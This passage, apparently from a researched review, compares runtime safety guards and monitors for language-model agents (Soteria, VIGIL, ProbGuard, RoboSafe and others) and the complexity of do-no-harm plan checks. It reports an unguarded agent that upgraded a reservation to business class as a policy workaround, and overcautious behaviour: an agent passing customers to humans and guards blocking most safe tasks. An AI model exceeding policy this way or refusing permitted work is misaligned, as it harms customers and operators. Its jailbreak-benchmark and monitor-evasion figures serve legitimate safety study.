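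The main argument for the plan is therefore that the agent completes more work, but the evidence for this is thinner. He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a plan. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, given translations of the same rules. In five runs on the airline tasks, with three repair attempts instead of eight, Soteria's agent completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec's completed 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Soteria had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

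### What the planning costs

He and colleagues timed each turn of the airline conversations, where a turn is one exchange between the customer and the agent.

| Model | Planner, median | Planner, 99th percentile | Carrying out the plan, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 s | 7.95 s | 0.93 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 s | 4.67 s | 0.87 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.83 s | 7.02 s | 0.62 s |
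| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 s | 7.84 s | 1.56 s |

For the two Claude models, planning took longer than acting. Half a second is very little time for a model to write a plan and Dafny to check it, so many turns probably needed little new planning. In the sub-plan test, GPT-5.4-mini had only 68 planning turns in 50 tasks. A customer whose request needs a new plan may wait several seconds.

The effect on the bill depends on the kind of task. The table below compares the airline tasks with 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that involve files, documents and a command line. In these jobs, the user makes one request at the start.

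| Tasks and model | Cost per task, unguarded | Cost per task, Soteria | Completed, unguarded | Completed without a violation, unguarded | Completed, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | $0.031 | $0.125 | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.318 | $0.796 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | $0.045 | $0.033 | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.972 | $0.431 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

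With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost $0.031 without a guard and $0.125 with Soteria, about four times as much. He and colleagues attribute the increase to replanning as the conversation goes on. Most of the increase comes from planning itself, since the task cost $0.102 with an unverified plan. The agent pays for planning and verification just once only when it knows the whole request at the start, as on Toolathlon, where Soteria cost less than no guard for all four models.

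For Opus on Toolathlon, the cost per completed task also fell, from about $3.20 without a guard to $2.30 with Soteria, so the saving does not come only from abandoned tasks.

### Do safety and useful work still conflict?

He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility "need not be traded off". Soteria's agents never broke a policy formula across 207 tasks and four models. For every model and benchmark, they completed more tasks without a violation than any alternative tested.

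As with Agent-C, the perfect conformance is by design because the monitor enforces the same formulas used for scoring. The formulas can also miss what the policy intends. In one unguarded run, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class because the airline lets customers cancel business bookings. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of their 24 airline formulas forbids it. An agent would conform fully if it paid for the upgrade with a card on file, looked up the reservation again, passed the flown-status check and then cancelled.

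On Toolathlon, preventing violations meant that some models completed fewer tasks. Without a guard, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, 8 of them with at least one violation. With Soteria, it completed 8, all without violations. Haiku's total fell from 7 to 4, GPT-5.4-mini's stayed at 5, and Gemini's rose from 6 to 7. Many Toolathlon rules are precautions, such as listing a folder before writing to it, and skipping one often does no damage. A user who mainly wants the job finished might reasonably prefer Opus without the guard.

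The results on customer-service tasks support the claim better. On retail tasks, Opus completed 53.5% without a guard and 90.4% with Soteria. The unguarded agent was often too cautious: it made the required change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human. When the agent had a plan that specified the next action, it always made the change. Some of this gain may come from Soteria's sub-plans, which gave its agent worked-out procedures, while the other systems had only the policy document.

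### Writing the specifications

He and colleagues spent a few hours preparing each of the three benchmarks. A language model drafted the contracts and formulas, and the researchers corrected them by going through the policy clause by clause. They ended up with 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. They made further corrections while auditing the test results, which a developer may not have the chance to do before the first real customer arrives.

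Spending a few hours makes sense for an airline that handles thousands of similar requests, but is harder to justify for a user with a single unusual task. Leaving the work entirely to a model is risky. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do much better, but a verifier could still prove that a plan satisfies a rule nobody intended.

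*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) has the user catch such errors. It extracts rules from a request, translates them into temporal logic and then back into plain language, and asks the user to confirm them. The user can also set how strict each rule is. PRISM, a general-purpose model checker, then tests the plan, and if the plan fails, the language model revises it.

In one VeriPlan example, a counsellor must escort three relatives to another room, one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone. The solution takes seven trips, including one that brings a relative back, which looks like a mistake when judged in isolation. In a study with 12 participants, people rated the plans and the system's usability higher with verification. However, VeriPlan handles only fixed sequences and does not check what happens when someone carries out the plan.

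Tool contracts need the same care as policy rules. Suppose the tape command's contract specifies that the thesis will be on tape afterwards. If the drive fails silently, an agent following a verified plan will then delete the only copy. Soteria compares each tool's result with its contract and aborts if they disagree, but this catches the failure only if it shows up in the result. For shell commands, Soteria's Toolathlon rules fall back on searching for text such as `rm -rf`, which leaves the same gap as AgentSpec's check for `rm`.

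Soteria also rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state. The plan language can repeat an action for each item in a list, but it can't express "edit the code and run the tests until they pass", which is how coding agents often work. The planner would have to set a maximum number of rounds and write each one out.

### Checking without a complete plan

Verification can be fast when developers fix the workflow in advance. Dantas and colleagues report that the verifier AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Agents that plan as they go have no predefined graph to check.

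*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead enforces rules about order and data flow on the trace. Its guard converts the agent's tool calls into a standard list of events. Claude Opus 4.6 then translates the written instructions that come with the agent's tools into formal rules, and Z3 checks whether the trace, including the pending call, breaks any of them.

Processing a trace took 4.38 seconds on average. Translation took 4.05 seconds (92.5%), the solver's check 0.27 seconds, and the conversion into events 0.06 seconds. Translation time did not increase with trace length, because the model reads only the run's vocabulary, which soon stops growing. If the guard repeated all three stages before each of 20 calls, it would add about 88 seconds. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules, which would cut this to about 11 seconds.

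VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations in recorded runs and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones. It missed a case in which a script made an unencrypted archive and deleted the original, because neither action appeared as a separate tool call. One false alarm came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The model dropped the word "bulk" when translating the rule, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. Without a plan, VIGIL cannot determine until the run ends whether the agent has carried out a required later step.

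A guard can also estimate what an agent is likely to do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each state combines yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", a probability of about 17%. PRISM uses the chain to calculate the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state, such as leaving the stove unattended for too long. The guard intervenes if this probability is below a threshold.

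Each calculation took 430 milliseconds. But the chain doesn't change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate the answer for every state in advance. Looking up an answer then took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models, 28 for models with 16 states and under 50 for those with 32. Five yes-or-no facts can produce 32 states, and each additional fact can double the number. In a driving simulator, monitoring took about 101 milliseconds.

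How the guard uses its prediction has a much larger effect than how long the prediction takes. In the household tasks, Wang and Wei compared stopping the robot with warning its language model so the model could reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
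| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevented more than four-fifths of the work that would otherwise have been completed. Issuing a warning instead preserved most of the work but allowed five times as many unsafe runs. The false alarm rate also depended on the threshold. In the driving simulator, ProbGuard flagged none of the safe scenarios at 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7.

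Wang and Wei learned each chain from only 30 runs. By their analysis, a formal guarantee of the household models' accuracy would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and the guarantee still would not cover errors from leaving an important fact out of the states.

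## Do the worst cases arise in the plans agents make?

The proof that the do-no-harm check is co-NP-complete uses plans built from logic formulas, unlike any an agent would make to free disk space, so it doesn't show how long the check takes on ordinary plans. The fast check for simple rules assumes a fixed order of steps, a known starting state and predictable effects. Real tasks often lack at least one of these, and checking can then be hard even for a rule as simple as "the thesis must never be lost".

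### Steps in no fixed order

An agent that starts several tool calls at once leaves their order open. *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (Nebel and Bäckström, 1994) gives the example of a robot that starts in a hall and has two errands. One is to go to room A, make a phone call and come back. The other is to go to room B, recharge and come back. The plan fixes the order of the three steps in each errand but lets the errands overlap, which allows 20 orders. Only two work, because the robot must return to the hall from one room before it can go to the other.

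A plan like this is valid if, in every allowed order, every step can run and the plan reaches the goal. Nebel and Bäckström prove that checking validity takes polynomial time if all effects are unconditional, so that an action always changes the same facts when it runs. A valid plan can't contain a step that might fail, so the checker can assume that all earlier steps have run and look for a step that might lack something it needs.

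Suppose step *b* needs fact *p*. The plan is invalid if some step that removes *p* can come before *b*, and no step that restores *p* has to come between them. It is also invalid if *p* is false at the start and no step that supplies it has to come before *b*. In the robot example, the robot must be in the hall to go to room B. The plan allows it to go to room A first and doesn't require it to return before going to room B, so the checker rejects the plan after comparing one pair of steps. For a plan of 40 steps that each need three facts, the check takes at most about 192,000 comparisons, whereas 40 unordered steps have about 8 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible orders.

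Assuming that the earlier steps ran doesn't hide any failures. If some order of the steps fails, every step before the first failure ran normally, so the test detects the missing fact that the failing step needed.

Nebel and Bäckström also prove that it can be NP-hard to predict a single consequence of such a plan, namely whether a given fact could hold after a given step. They assume that steps that can't run have no effect and that the rest of the plan continues. The problem is NP-complete even if every action only replaces one fact with another, like moving a marker along an arrow between two points. In their proof, the ordering rules prevent the marker from using both arrows in certain pairs, and finding a route under such restrictions is a known NP-complete problem.

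The two results are compatible because a validity check can stop at the first possible failure, while a prediction has to continue past it. Which steps fail depends on the order of all the other steps.

Language-model agents often work under the harder conditions. When a command fails, the agent usually gets an error message and continues, and many scripts also continue after an error. A guard can avoid the problem by rejecting any plan with a step that might fail in some order. Conditional effects also make validity checking co-NP-complete, as hard as predicting what must hold in every order. The deletion in the disk example has a conditional effect because it destroys the thesis only if there is no tape copy. But a developer can turn the condition into a requirement, so that the deletion can't run without a tape copy, and the fast test then applies. The agent can also commit to one order,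 but it must then run its steps one after another.

### Facts nobody has looked up

Planning researchers call a plan *conformant* if it works from every possible starting state without the agent gathering any information along the way. If 30 yes-or-no facts are unknown, there are about a billion possible starting states.

If the actions' effects are unconditional, the checker can simulate the plan once instead of separately for each possible starting state. It marks each fact as true, false or unknown, and rejects the plan if a step needs a fact that isn't known to be true.

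Conditional effects make the problem co-NP-complete, as a shortened version of the six-action plan from the do-no-harm proof shows. This version keeps only C1, C2 and G. The agent doesn't know whether x and y are true, and the disaster is now b being true. The plan causes the disaster from two of the four starting states, those in which exactly one of x and y is true. These are the solutions of the original formula. The same translation works for any 3-SAT formula, so the resulting plan is safe from every starting state if and only if the formula has no solution. The problem is in co-NP because one bad starting state is enough to prove a plan unsafe.

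This plan has a fixed order and only one rule, that b must stay false. The difficulty comes entirely from what the agent doesn't know, which it can often find out. Thirty read-only calls, such as listing the contents of the tape, reduce a billion starting states to one. These calls take time, and the answers can go out of date if something else changes the files before the agent acts.

### Chance

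If tools sometimes fail at random, a plan causes harm with some probability. Calculating that probability exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any. In the three-action plan above, suppose that x and y are each true with probability one half. The probability of disaster is then the number of solutions divided by the number of possible assignments, or 2/4.

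Estimating the probability is much easier. A checker can simulate the plan repeatedly with random outcomes and count how often the harm occurs. About 18,400 runs are enough, by a standard statistical bound, to estimate the probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many random events the plan contains. At a microsecond per run, that takes about 18 milliseconds.

Sampling works less well for rare harms. To be 95% confident that a plan destroys the thesis less than once in a million runs, a checker needs about three million simulated runs without a loss. These runs take three seconds in total if each takes a microsecond, but 35 days if each takes a second in a sandbox.

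### Interleaved procedures

A rule might allow an agent to delete files only as part of an approved archiving procedure. The guard must then identify the procedure each action belongs to. This is an example of checking a *hierarchical* plan, in which approved methods break a job into tasks and the tasks into actions.

The check takes polynomial time, like parsing a sentence with a grammar, if the agent always finishes one procedure before it starts the next, but it is NP-complete if the agent can switch back and forth between procedures. Suppose the actions are a, b, c, d, e and f, and the approved procedures are {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {d, e, f}. A checker that assigns c, d and e to the second procedure can't account for a, b and f, so it has to go back and use the first and third procedures. With many overlapping procedures, this becomes the problem of covering a set exactly with given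 groups of three, a standard NP-complete problem.

The agent can remove this difficulty by labelling each action with the procedure it belongs to. The guard then only has to check the labels. Soteria's plans similarly call each verified sub-plan by name.

### A puzzle game with a cat and a train

*Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) reports some early measurements for the do-no-harm test itself. Benninger wrote planners that search for plans passing the test and tried them on four puzzles in a modified version of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates onto goal squares. In this version, the player can crush a cat by walking or pushing a crate onto its square. A train also runs at fixed times and crashes if a crate is on the track.

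Every planner had an hour per puzzle. One planner ignored harm. Another ignored harm while searching but applied the sub-plan test to each plan that reached the goal. A third steered away from states with more harms, whatever their cause, and then tested finished plans. A fourth applied the test to unfinished plans as well, to guide its search. The ranges below cover runs with and without a standard estimate of the distance to the goal.

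| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan length, ignoring harm | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan length, passing do-no-harm | 10 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Search time, ignoring harm | 0.001–0.006 s | 0.001 s | 0.001–0.003 s | 0.001–0.003 s |
| Search time, testing finished plans | 0.002–0.010 s | 0.035–0.040 s | 0.22–0.63 s | 809–851 s |
| Search time, counting harms, then testing | 0.008–0.011 s | 0.037–0.039 s | 0.17–0.21 s | 744–775 s |
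| Search time, testing unfinished plans too | 0.009–0.015 s | 0.68–3.52 s | 0.25–0.32 s | over an hour |

Puzzle 4 differs from puzzle 3 only in adding a train crash at the first time step, which the player can't prevent. That change made the planners that apply the do-no-harm test at least 1,200 times slower, while the planner that ignored harm was as fast as before. In puzzle 3, the right plan ends with no harm, so it passes after one simulation. In puzzle 4, the crash is part of every outcome, so the planner has to run all 2<sup>22</sup> sub-plans, about 4.2 million, to confirm that the player isn't responsible.

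Rejecting bad plans was much faster. In one run on puzzle 4, the planner that tested only finished plans examined 4,674 of them. It could reject most of them after trying the empty sub-plan, because the cat survives if the player does nothing. The sub-plan test is therefore slowest on the plans it approves.

The final approval must have taken almost all the time on puzzle 4, or about 0.18 milliseconds per sub-plan. At that speed, approving a 30-action plan would take a little over two days, and approving a 40-action plan would take about six years.

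The way the puzzles represent moves can also lead the checker to approve a harmful plan. Benninger's planning software turned "move right" into a separate action for each square, such as "move right from square 2 to square 3". If the checker leaves out an earlier move, the player is on a different square, so the later moves can't run and the checker skips them too. It may then miss a sub-plan that would have prevented a crash. When Benninger rewrote the moves so that they worked from any square, the planner found the right plan for a small example. But preparing the example for the search took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, so Benninger ran the four puzzles with the original moves.

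An agent's shell commands could cause the same problem. If the checker leaves out the command that creates a folder, every later command that names the folder fails, so the re-run shows little about what those commands would have done elsewhere.

### Structure that shrinks the search

Most of the 4.2 million re-runs in puzzle 4 were unnecessary. The train arrives at the first time step, and Benninger's description of the game includes no way to undo a crash, so the player's later moves could not have affected it. A checker that left those moves out of the search would have run very few sub-plans.

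Benninger suggests merging sub-plans that lead to the same state. After each action, the checker keeps one copy of every state that some sub-plan can reach, and applies the next action to each of them. If there are never more than *s* such states, the checker applies actions at most *n* × *s* times for a plan of *n* actions. In the disk example, the logs, the cache and the thesis have 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible combinations, which also determine the disk use. For a forty-action plan that affects nothing else, the checker can therefore get an exact answer with at most 640 applications instead of a trillion re-runs.

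Merging doesn't help if each action changes something different, but the checker may be able to split the problem. Suppose an agent copies forty files to tape and deletes the originals, using 80 actions. There are 2<sup>80</sup> sub-plans, but what happens to each file depends on only two of the actions. Checking the files separately takes 40 × 4 = 160 short re-runs.

A plan defeats both methods only if it has many actions with separate, lasting effects and a later action whose result depends on all of them together. The plans in the do-no-harm proof have this structure, and some coding work may too. For example, an agent might edit forty source files and then run a script that releases the program only if its tests pass. Whether the program is released can depend on how all the edits interact.

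Even then, a checker can avoid trying every combination by translating the sub-plan test into a logical formula and giving it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment of values that makes a formula true. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They set a variable to a trial value, derive the consequences and, when they reach a contradiction, add a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it.

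The six-action plan from the do-no-harm proof is easy for such a solver. The harm is that b is false at the end, so the solver looks for a sub-plan that makes b true. It must leave out B, which always makes b false, and keep G, because nothing else makes b true. It must also keep C1 and C2, because G makes b true only if both tests succeed. If the solver then guesses that X stays, C2 requires y to be false, so the solver leaves out Y. It has then found a harmless sub-plan among 64 candidates with one guess.

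Solvers also do well on many much larger problems. MIT's *SAT Algorithms* (2020), a set of lecture notes, says SAT can often be solved very efficiently in practice, though some practical instances still take exponential time. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow goes further and argues that few real-world problems other than breaking codes would still need P to equal NP.

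These are reasons to expect many checks to be fast, but they don't guarantee that a guard will finish every check within a set time. A developer who uses a solver still has to decide what happens when the solver runs out of time.

### Leaving out at most a few actions

A checker can also limit the sub-plan test by leaving out no more than *k* actions at a time. For 50 actions and *k* = 2, it runs the full plan once, 50 versions with one action missing and 1,225 versions with two missing, for a total of 1,276 runs. The full test would need about 10<sup>15</sup> runs.

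| Most actions left out | Re-runs for 50 actions | Time at 0.18 milliseconds each | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 9 milliseconds | 51 seconds |
| 2 | 1,276 | 0.23 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 20,876 | 3.8 seconds | 5.8 hours |
| 4 | 251,176 | 45 seconds | 2.9 days |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6,400 years | 36 million years |

The limited test never wrongly flags a plan under the do-no-harm definition, because any harmless sub-plan it finds is a real one. But it can miss harm that has several sufficient causes. The lamp and candle that Lindner and colleagues used to explain means and ends can illustrate this. Suppose an agent turns on the lamp and lights the candle in a room containing photographic film, which light will ruin. Leaving out either action alone doesn't save the film, because the other still lights the room, so a test with *k* = 1 passes the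 plan.

Adding the empty plan to the test catches this case with one more simulation, since the film survives if the agent does nothing. Suppose instead the sun is about to rise, and the agent closes the shutters before it turns on the lamp and lights the candle. If the agent does nothing, the sun ruins the film. The film survives only in a sub-plan that closes the shutters and leaves out both lights, so the checker needs *k* = 2. If the agent also switches on a torch, the checker needs *k* = 3.

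Agents could easily produce this kind of redundancy by retrying. An agent that isn't sure whether a deletion worked may delete the file, then its folder, then everything that matches a pattern. A checker can treat such attempts as one group and leave them out together. If 50 actions fall into ten groups, there are only 1,024 combinations of groups. But this fails if a group also contains a protective action, such as the tape copy, because the checker then never leaves out the harmful actions while keeping the copy.

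### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

Two AI systems refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup> steps, according to Computational Complexity, so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate algorithm. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both algorithms also count solutions, so they apply to the probability problem above.

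The refutation leaves P versus NP open, and do-no-harm is still co-NP-complete, because the proof assumes nothing about how slow 3-SAT actually is.

Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, although Fortnow points out that a failed hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. One such bound applied to the do-no-harm check. The translation from 3-SAT turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a plan of n + m + 2 actions, so the hypothesis implied that the time for the check grows exponentially with the length of the plan in the worst case.

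*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers most of these bounds from an older and weaker assumption, which the new algorithms don't contradict. This is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, proposed by Stearns and Hunt in 1990, which holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2<sup>L<sup>1−ε</sup></sup> steps for inputs of length L, for any constant ε > 0. The paper proves that a problem inherits almost the same bound if a 3-SAT formula can be translated into it without much increase in size. The do-no-harm translation meets this condition. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no checker can reduce the exponent from the length of the plan to, say, its 0.99th power.

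A faster 3-SAT algorithm also may not be faster than trying every sub-plan. To use it, a checker has to write the sub-plan test as a formula. The obvious formula has one variable for whether each action is kept and one for each fact after each step. For 40 actions and 100 facts, that is about 4,000 variables, while a brute-force search only has to decide whether to keep or skip each of the 40 actions.

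A more compact translation adds new variables only for the facts that an action tests or changes. If each action tests or changes at most a fixed number of yes-or-no facts, the formula grows in proportion to the number of actions. The October algorithms then give a sub-plan test whose worst-case time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of actions. The old lower bound is therefore false for these plans, not just unsupported.

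But a small increase in the number of variables can cancel this advantage. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solutions must form a connected network, where the natural translation needs about n log n variables instead of n. Plans would also lose the advantage if the number of facts per action grew in proportion to the logarithm of the plan's length.

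The algorithms are also useless at any practical size. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer. It would also search over all the variables of the formula, not just the actions. If a forty-action plan becomes a formula with 160 variables, the algorithm has 2<sup>160</sup> assignments to try, while the plan has only 2<sup>40</sup> sub-plans.

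Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that for formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would overtake the best older methods for counting solutions at about 2<sup>33858</sup> clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower the figure to about 2<sup>420</sup>, still far more than the roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm built the same way can gain anything below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. Fortnow expects that no version of the new method will ever beat CDCL in practice.

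### What nobody has measured yet

Nobody appears to have measured how often hard cases arise in the plans of language-model agents. Based on Puzzle 4, the cases to look for are runs that end with a harm that would have happened even if the agent had done nothing. It would also help to count the actions that could have affected that harm and the different states the sub-plans reach. Benninger designed the puzzles to test the planners, so they can't provide these measurements.

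Plan lengths give a partial answer. In Soteria's airline tests, the median plan had 11 states or fewer. These plans can't loop, so one path through a plan of that size has at most ten actions and 1,024 sub-plans, which brute force would check in about 0.2 seconds at Benninger's speed. Brute force would be far too slow for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls, and it is unknown whether merging, splitting or a solver would be enough.

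Researchers could start with simulated environments, such as the airline and shop tasks, where the tools are ordinary programs and the data can be reset exactly. They would first have to decide what it means to leave out an action. The sub-plan test repeats all the other actions unchanged, but an agent that plans as it goes might have acted differently after seeing a different result. Letting the agent choose again may be more realistic, but each re-run would need new model calls, and the agent's choices may vary between re-runs. At two seconds per step, one re-run of a twenty-step task takes 40 seconds, and leaving out at most two actions at a time takes 211 re-runs, or more than two hours.

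## Do dearer checks prevent more harm, and how much useful work do they block?

A developer who pays for a slower check expects it to prevent more harm. Most published figures can't show whether it does, because each team tested its own guard with its own agent and tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, instead ran six guards with the same agent on the same tasks. (They are not the team that developed AgentSpec.)

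### Six guards for one household robot

The agent controls a robot in a simulated home. For each instruction, a language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) writes a sequence of basic actions, such as picking up an object or turning on an appliance. Wang and colleagues used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, which could lead to fires, electric shocks or poisoning. They combined the unsafe instructions with five known attack methods. The harm rates below are averages over the five methods.

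A guard can work at three stages. At the perception stage, it checks the instruction before the agent plans. At the planning stage, it checks the finished plan. At the control stage, it checks each action just before the robot performs it.

AgentSpec matches each action against written rules. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are models trained to label their input as safe or unsafe, and each can work at the perception or planning stage, with or without a picture from the robot's camera. RoboGuard uses a language model to turn general safety rules into temporal logic formulas for the current room, then tests the plan against them and triggers replanning if the plan fails. MADRA uses several language-model agents to debate the instruction. RoboSafe uses a model to reason about every action and write small logical tests for it.

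| Guard (text input only) | Stage | Guard's own time per safe task | Total time, relative to no guard | Unsafe instructions that led to harm | Safe instructions wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.00 | 47.74% | | 64.77% |
| AgentSpec | control | 0.00 s | 1.03 | 35.55% | 3.36% | 63.76% |
| Llama Guard | perception | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 | 20.10% | 2.68% | under 63.76% |
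| Llama Guard | planning | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 | 21.18% | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| EMBGuard | planning | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 | 19.62% | 31.10% | 45.82% |
| RoboGuard | planning | 7.59 s | 2.77 | 23.85% | over 3.36% | under 63.76% |
| MADRA | perception | 9.72 s | 2.67 | 13.41% | over 3.36% | under 63.76% |
| RoboSafe | control | 22.81 s | 4.45 | 5.75% | 91.00% | 11.33% |

The time ranges cover all the versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard that Wang and colleagues tested.

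AgentSpec, the fastest guard, added almost no time and lowered task completion by only one percentage point, but it prevented the least harm, at about a quarter. RoboSafe, the slowest, prevented the most harm, at 88%. But it also stopped nine out of ten safe instructions, and a robot that completes only 11% of its tasks would be of little use to most people.

Between these extremes, slower checks did not reliably prevent more harm. RoboGuard took at least twelve times as long as Llama Guard and prevented less harm. MADRA took about two seconds longer than RoboGuard and prevented much more. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, MADRA lost this advantage. Its harm rate was 24.60%, against 23.70% for RoboGuard and 17.69% for Llama Guard at the perception stage. RoboSafe still had the lowest rate, 15.07%, but this was less than three percentage points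 below Llama Guard's.

### Why a blocked task can look fast

As with SeerGuard, a guard that stops tasks early can lower the average in the total-time column. Suppose an unguarded agent takes 20 seconds per task, and a guard takes half a second and stops 10% of tasks before the agent starts planning. The average is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5 seconds, so the guarded agent looks 7.5% faster. The same effect probably explains why one version of EMBGuard had a ratio of 0.96.

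Dividing the time by the share of tasks completed corrects for this. AgentSpec's robot used about 5% more time per completed task than the unguarded one. EMBGuard's used 1.4 to 1.6 times as much at the planning stage, and RoboSafe's used about 25 times as much.

How much work an agent wastes on a dangerous task depends on the stage at which the guard stops it. Tasks that Llama Guard stopped at the perception stage took 2–6% as long as the same tasks without a guard. Those it stopped at the planning stage took 30–88% as long, because the guard had to wait for a complete plan. AgentSpec's rule matching takes almost no time, but the tasks it stopped still took 51–115% as long, because the agent had finished planning and the robot had carried out some of the plan. Tasks that RoboGuard stopped took up to 381% as long, because each rejected plan led to another round of planning.

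Llama Guard did not benefit from the extra detail available to a later check. Its harm rate was about the same at both stages, but its false alarms rose from 2.68% to 21.67% at the later one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, an instruction to make toast sounds harmless, but the plan may include picking up a knife and turning on an appliance.

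### Safe tasks lost for each harm prevented

The robot tests used equal numbers of safe and unsafe instructions, but real users presumably give a robot far more safe instructions than unsafe ones. The next table assumes 10,000 instructions, of which 1% are as dangerous as the unsafe ones in the tests.

| Guard and planner | Harms prevented | Safe tasks lost | Safe tasks lost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
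| AgentSpec, GPT-4o | 12 | 100 | 8 |
| RoboSafe, GPT-4o | 42 | 5,291 | 126 |
| Llama Guard at the perception stage, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24 | 264 | 11 |
| RoboSafe, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27 | 4,072 | 152 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, replacing Llama Guard with RoboSafe would prevent two or three more harms but block about 3,800 more safe tasks. A developer might accept that tradeoff if each harm were a house fire, but many users would turn RoboSafe off and lose its protection.

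### RoboSafe's developers report far fewer lost tasks

*RoboSafe* (2025), the paper that introduced the guard, reports far less disruption in tests with the same simulator and the same collection of household tasks. The guard lowered the average share of unsafe tasks that the robot carried out from 84.11% to 4.78%, while completion of safe tasks fell from 96.22% to 89.00%.

The agents differed, which may explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues' agent writes all its actions at once, while two of the three agents in *RoboSafe* reason between actions or learn from failed attempts. Without guards, agents completed 96% of safe tasks in one study and 65% in the other, so the agents or the scoring must have differed considerably.

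The reported times differ even more. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds with the guard and 0.13 without, counting only verification and executing actions. A call to a hosted model normally takes much longer than the 0.02-second difference, so the measurement probably omits some of the guard's reasoning. Wang and colleagues' figure of 22.81 seconds is more useful to somebody waiting for the robot.

The two studies agree about AgentSpec. In the RoboSafe tests, it lowered task completion by only five percentage points, but the robot still carried out 66% of the unsafe tasks.

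### How false alarms add up

Suppose a guard wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability *f*. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>. For *f* = 1% and *n* = 50, that chance is 39%.

| False alarms per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
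| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a 50-action task below 5%, the guard must wrongly block no more than about one harmless action in a thousand. The formula also suggests how RoboSafe could stop 91% of safe instructions while judging most actions correctly, since a false alarm rate of 21% per action would be enough in a ten-action task.

The 0.4% in the first row is the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. At that rate, a false alarm is more likely than not over 200 checks. Anthropic returns the reason for the block to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to only one retry. The agent stops working autonomously only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms alone would take about 5,000 checks on average to reach 20.

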